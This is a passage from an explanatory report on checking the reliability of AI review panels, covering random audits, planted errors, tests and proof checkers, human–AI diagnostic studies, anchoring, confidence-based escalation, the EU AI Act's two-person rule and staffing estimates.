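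In the running example, 300 audits should find about 2.5 errors, with an 8% chance of finding none. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the audits would find only 0.3 errors on average, and two or more about 4% of the time. Even two errors would therefore be a useful warning that the reviewers share mistakes.

At 15 minutes each, 300 audits take 75 hours. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits without an error. Random audits are therefore a good way to measure a fairly common problem, but they can't easily rule out a rare disaster. An organisation can audit dangerous kinds of output more heavily, as long as it calculates a separate error rate for each kind.

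The sample should come from the approvals, because a random sample of all verdicts can miss false accepts. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security researchers audited 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the model's verdicts. They disagreed with the model on two, both of which it had wrongly rejected. A false accept turned up only in a check of every finding the model had accepted.

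An audit also misses errors the auditor doesn't recognise. If the auditor misses one error in five, finding none in 300 outputs shows only that the true rate is below about 1.25%. An auditor built on the same model as the reviewers might miss far more.

### Planted errors

Auditors who check outputs at random spend most of their time on correct ones. An organisation can learn faster by planting known errors in the normal flow of work and counting how many get unanimous approval. In the running example, 300 planted errors should produce about 20 false consensuses, compared with 2.5 from the 300 audits. The organisation has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the outputs.

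The panel should also review clean copies. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by objecting to everything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with four planted errors each. Spreading the errors across three copies keeps the number in each closer to what a reviewer might find in a real paper.

Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted contradictions into 257 papers on AI. When a contradiction affected one of a paper's main claims, their AI system caught it in at least one of four reviews more than 70% of the time. For papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of real errors, the system identified the reported error in only 16%, or 26% counting similar criticisms.

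Some of that gap may be due to the subject, since most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics and the system was designed for machine learning. But the gap is large enough to treat a panel's score on planted errors as an optimistic estimate. It is best to model the planted errors on past failures, but even then the test won't cover a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

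### Executable tests

A *grounded check* tests an output against something outside the reviewers' own knowledge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks several kinds by strength. Proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment lower and a model's opinion last.

The usual grounded check for software is to run tests, but tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Opus 4.8's fixes for 500 real software problems in *SWE-Proof*. They wrote formal descriptions of the correct behaviour and found that about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input.

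The share of passing outputs that are wrong depends on the task. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), only 4 of 216 bug fixes that passed the tests (1.9%) were wrong, perhaps because each one started from a nearly correct program. In a sample of 101 programs written from scratch, 6.5% of those that passed were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two reasons why tests miss errors. The tests may never run the changed code, or they may run it without checking the behaviour that matters. To address the second problem, the researchers wrote plausible but wrong fixes and added tests that rejected them.

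Stricter tests can reject correct work, though. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers revised or removed problematic added tests in 53 of that project's 500 tasks. The revised tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. Many of those fixes may be wrong, but a test can also reject a valid solution because it differs from the one the test's author had in mind.

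### Proof checkers and flawed specifications

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. It gives much stronger assurance than a test, because the proof covers every case the statement allows. A panel's approval adds little to a proof that has passed the checker, but reviewers may still need to check whether it proves the right statement.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined collections of mathematical problems written for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Their programs found 398 definite faults across about 10,000 entries, counting repeated versions of the same problems. Some statements were trivially true because nothing could satisfy their conditions. Others left out a necessary condition or part of the question. Lean's rules can also change a statement's meaning. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the statement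 uses natural numbers.

A correct proof can also be irrelevant. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a submission with 21 machine-checked theorems, none of which helped to establish its main target, which remained unproved.

The same difficulty arises when an AI writes the specification for its own code. In the study by Ma and colleagues, giving Claude a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to 95%. When Claude wrote the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed described only part of the required behaviour, so a faulty program could satisfy them.

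References can mislead reviewers in a similar way. On the self-contradictory claims from Zhou and Lin, the same reviewers accepted about 14% of the false claims with references and 1.3% without them. The reviewers were probably so focused on comparing each claim with its source that they overlooked the contradiction within the claim. Those references were sound but irrelevant to the error. If a reference is wrong, every reviewer who trusts it can approve the same false statement.

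Ma and colleagues used several checks on their specifications that would also suit other kinds of test:

1. Try the original faulty program. A specification that accepts it is too weak.
2. Make small changes to a correct program that should break it, and see whether the specification rejects them.
3. Have separate reviewers try to write a wrong program that satisfies the specification.
4. Run correct programs too, to find out whether the specification is too strict.

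These checks find many faults, but none can prove that a formal specification matches an informal request. If a customer asked for revenue growth without acquisitions and the specification includes only "revenue growth", a program can meet the specification and pass every check while calculating the wrong figure.

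## Where human reviewers fit

Someone who knew what the customer meant by revenue growth could catch that last mistake, even though the program passes every check. People may also make different mistakes than language models do, in which case adding a person to the panel could provide more information than adding another equally accurate model. But a person who glances at three approvals and adds a fourth contributes very little, so it matters when people review the output and what they have already seen.

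### Whether people and models err on different cases

The best evidence comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had already given 40,762 answers to these cases. The researchers had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, list the five most likely diagnoses for each case. They then combined the answers:

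1. Software matched each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms counted as the same answer.
2. A diagnosis got one point for being first on somebody's list, half a point for being second, a third of a point for being third, and so on.
3. The researchers weighted the points by accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one.
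4. The diagnosis with the most points came first on the combined list.

Four of the five models did better than the average physician. Yet pairing any of the models with one physician was more accurate than using the model alone. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also improved the group.

The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. The models also agreed with one another on wrong diagnoses more often than they agreed with physicians.

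Still, the physicians' and models' errors were not independent, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and if errors were independent, they would have missed it in the same share of the cases a model missed. The model with the fewest misses failed on 34% of cases, and individual physicians missed the diagnosis in 70% of those. Both therefore missed it in about 24% of all cases, compared with 17% expected by chance. That is an error correlation of about 0.3, and the correlation is nearly the same for the model with the most misses.

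The gains may be smaller for a review panel, because mistaken approvals are all the same answer, while wrong diagnoses can scatter over thousands of possibilities. They may also be smaller with newer models, since the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and physicians helped the best one least. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for clinical practice because the platform may favour instructive cases over routine ones.

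People also share errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time individually. Their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% expected if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task made participants' remaining errors more varied, even though they used the same tool.

More recent evidence that people and models differ is harder to interpret. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, found a correlation of only 0.233 between people's first judgments and the AI's recommendations. But this measures how much their verdicts agree, not whether they make the same errors, and someone who guessed would agree with the AI even less.

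### Whether people take over the models' errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found strongly correlated errors among forecasting models and looked for signs that people had adopted those errors. In the first of its three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent votes. For comparison, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

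The contrast is less striking than it looks, because unpredictable events can produce highly correlated errors without any shared bias. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities independently of each other and of the events, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The human figures also come from different questions.

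The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models, though, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with their 0.161 to 0.183. Part of the crowd's advantage may come from following the news, since the models had only each question's title and background.

The second study in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* followed 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' but also towards the actual outcomes. Once the analysis accounted for the outcomes, the models' apparent influence was indistinguishable from zero (0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy an AI.

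The third study compared the topics on which people and models overestimated the chance of an event. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. If the first figure is right, the models may have learned existing human biases from their training text, and people could share those errors without consulting a model. But the comparison covered only five topics, and the change in correlation could easily be due to chance.

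### Who should look first

A person can judge an output before seeing the AI's verdict, after seeing it, or only when other reviewers disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these arrangements using ten existing datasets with 41,809 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos.

Usually, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. Alternatively, a person and the AI can judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing the AI's advice. In a simulation that paired people who had judged the same case unaided, this second arrangement was more accurate than the usual one in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

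The alternative amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI, in which the second person votes only when it could change the result. If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the decision is right with probability:

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

If the human reviewers and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 89.6%. But in one dataset of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. The formula then gives about 70%, so the organisation would do better to use the AI alone.

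The next table shows how often the final decision was right when the first person and the AI initially disagreed.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI was right (%) | AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34 | 80 |
| A second person, unaided | 71 | 47 |

People mostly kept their own first answer, whether or not the AI was right. The alternative did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement, a serious drawback for an organisation mainly worried about AI errors. The alternative also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and Berger and colleagues didn't test how well the usual arrangement would do with the same extra labour.

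*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether 70 doctors did better on diagnostic cases when they saw an AI's analysis before or after answering. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and neither clearly beat the AI alone.

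Doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI system. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it was following them. This influence of an earlier verdict on a later one is called *anchoring*, and it can affect either the person or the AI. An organisation can prevent it by keeping each first verdict hidden until both are recorded.

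### When non-experts check an AI's answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could catch an AI's mistakes in subjects they didn't know well. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first gave a probability for each choice. They then saw GPT-4's answer, revised the probability, did about 20 minutes of online research and gave a final probability. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested.

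GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so their research didn't improve on accepting the AI's answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after their research. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The research was of some use, because participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

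These were non-experts working on deliberately difficult questions with an old model, and specialists would probably do better. The suggestions were also poor, as experts thought only 39% of those GPT-4 gave on questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, the people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often. The researchers suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That can raise accuracy even if nobody spots a faulty argument, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

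### Double reading in breast screening

Many breast-screening programmes already use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram separately. A further discussion or another reader may settle difficult cases. Programmes have tried adding AI at several points in this process.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them look for cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that their reading workload fell by 44%.

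Screening can find more cancers and still miss as many dangerous ones, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported reading wasn't appreciably worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

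MASAI is strong evidence for using AI to direct human attention, and at least one human still read every examination. The trial can't show which order of work is best, because the AI both assigned the readers and assisted them.

ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, came closer to testing the AI as a separate panel member. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The trial also tested AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result, but a high AI score sent the examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

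In screening, the AI is a specialised image reader, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal many of its mistakes. Many review panels lack these advantages, so the screening results don't show that a language model could replace one of two people checking legal advice.

### Measuring anchoring

An organisation can measure how its own reviewers respond to AI verdicts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing US Military Academy participants with the general public, has a design that it could copy. Participants identified an aircraft, saw a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and then kept or changed their answer. A control group received no recommendation. For a review panel, the test would work like this:

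1. Have people record sealed verdicts on outputs with known answers.
2. Show them AI verdicts, some right and some wrong, chosen at random.
3. Record their revised verdicts separately.
4. Have a control group reconsider without seeing an AI verdict.
5. Calculate the *correction rate*, the share of wrong first verdicts that people corrected, and the *misleading rate*, the share of right first verdicts that they changed to wrong ones.

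*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) applies these two rates to doctors' diagnoses. Suppose a person rejects 80 of 100 wrong answers, but only 60 after seeing that an AI approved them all. The misleading rate is 20/80, or 25%, and false accepts double from 20 to 40. If a control group drops only two correct rejections when it reconsiders without seeing the AI's verdict, most of the change comes from that verdict.

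A person who never listens to the AI would have a misleading rate of zero but would also correct nothing. Berger and colleagues separate the ability to recognise good advice from the general willingness to take it. Their measure of that ability is:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In their data, people who disagreed with the AI accepted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice, so d′ is −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43. A d′ of zero would mean they couldn't tell correct advice from wrong advice at all. Someone who accepted 84% of the correct advice and 16% of the wrong advice would score about 2.

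This test covers only reviewers who have already committed to an answer, and they may be unusually reluctant to change it. Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first may never form their own opinion. To measure that effect, the organisation can randomly hide the AI's verdict from some reviewers and compare their error rates with those of reviewers who saw it from the start.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

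When reviewers disagree, an organisation can send the output to a person. It can also do so when a single model isn't confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a way to set the confidence threshold so that the model's accepted verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. Their models chose the better of two answers, but the method also works for approving or rejecting one:

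1. Collect a few hundred outputs that people have labelled, and use the majority label for each.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold. Among the outputs that pass it, count how often the model disagrees with the label.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for luck in the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step until this limit exceeds the tolerated rate, α. Use the last threshold that passed.

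If c(x) is the model's confidence on output x and λ is the threshold, the guarantee is:

P(model agrees with people | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the labelled sample was misleading. Suppose 300 labelled outputs pass the threshold and the model disagrees with people on six of them, or 2%. With δ at 10%, the upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 3.5%. The threshold is therefore acceptable if the tolerance is 5% but not if it is 3%.

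The models tended to overstate their confidence. Jung and colleagues got a better measure by prompting the same model five times with examples of different people's labels and averaging the results. They also started with a cheap model and moved to a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence was low. On a set of chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, this system judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 agreed with people only 78% of the time when it judged every case.

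The guarantee is about agreement with people, so if the model shares a misconception with the people who provided the labels, its agreement with them counts as a success. The guarantee is also an average, so a model could be reliable on common outputs and still be wrong on most outputs of a rare, dangerous kind.

The tolerance also has to suit the task. A model that approved everything in the running example could pass a test for 85% agreement, since 90% of the answers are correct. An organisation worried about false accepts should apply the method to approvals alone, with a tolerance well below the normal share of wrong outputs.

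Finally, the labelled outputs must resemble the ones the system will judge. The method's guarantee held when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from models that weren't in the labelled sample, but it may not hold under every change. Somebody also has to handle the 37% of cases that the system left unjudged. People disagreed more about such cases, so these are likely to take longer than average.

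### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require two human reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm, so the exception may matter a great deal.

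Like the Act's logging duties for Annex III systems, the requirement now applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. It allows the two people who verify a match to come from different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator.

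The rule doesn't guarantee two independent opinions, because both people start from a match the system proposed and the article doesn't require anyone to hide the system's confidence score from them. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI, but awareness may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which incorrect advice misled physicians even after training about AI. A stricter procedure would have each person compare the images with several similar faces before learning which one the system chose.

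### How many people a panel needs

In the running example with a correlation of 0.4, the three AI reviewers give split verdicts on about 106 of the 1,000 answers. A person spending 15 minutes on each could settle those in 26 hours, compared with 250 hours for reading all 1,000. The table assumes that the person, like each AI reviewer, approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones.

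| Who decides | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 900) | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three AI reviewers | 17.5 | 35.1 | 0 |
| Person settles split verdicts, with errors unrelated to the AI reviewers' | 12.6 | 15.3 | 26 |
| Person settles split verdicts, with the same error pattern as a fourth AI reviewer | 17.5 | 35.1 | 26 |
| Person reads everything alone | 20 | 45 | 250 |

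The first and third rows are identical for any group of interchangeable reviewers. If the person is no more accurate than the AI reviewers and shares their errors to the same degree, having them settle split verdicts is no better than a majority vote. The 26 hours are worth spending only if the person is more accurate, makes different mistakes or has evidence that the AI reviewers lack.

Having a person read the unanimous approvals as well takes far more time for each error caught. Reading all of them, about 818, would take 205 hours, and only 6.8 are wrong. A person whose errors were unrelated to the AI reviewers' would catch about 5.5 of these, at 37 hours each. A person whose errors overlapped with theirs as much as a fourth AI reviewer's would catch 1.8, at 112 hours each. That much time may be worthwhile for medical advice, but most organisations will have to settle for a random audit.

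Suppose the 1,000 answers arrive every day and each person can do five hours of careful checking a day. Reading every answer would take 50 people. Settling the split verdicts would take between five and six, and auditing a random 5% of the unanimous approvals would take about two more. A team of eight could do both, and would complete 300 audits in about eight working days.

Fatigue is another reason to choose carefully what people read. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Radiologists face this in screening. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, they read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. In the running example, someone who checked 20 unanimous approvals a day would see a wrong one about every six days. About five of every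 20 split verdicts are wrong, so someone checking those has more reason to stay alert.

Even there, tiredness can cancel the benefit. If a tired person approved 40% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, the panel would accept about 18 wrong answers, slightly more than the AI reviewers would accept by majority vote without any human work. The organisation can check for this by comparing how many planted errors people catch early and late in the day.

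People may also lose skill if they always work with AI. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared results before and after adoption, so something else may have caused the decline. Having people judge some outputs with the AI verdicts hidden would give them practice and supply the sealed verdicts for measuring anchoring.
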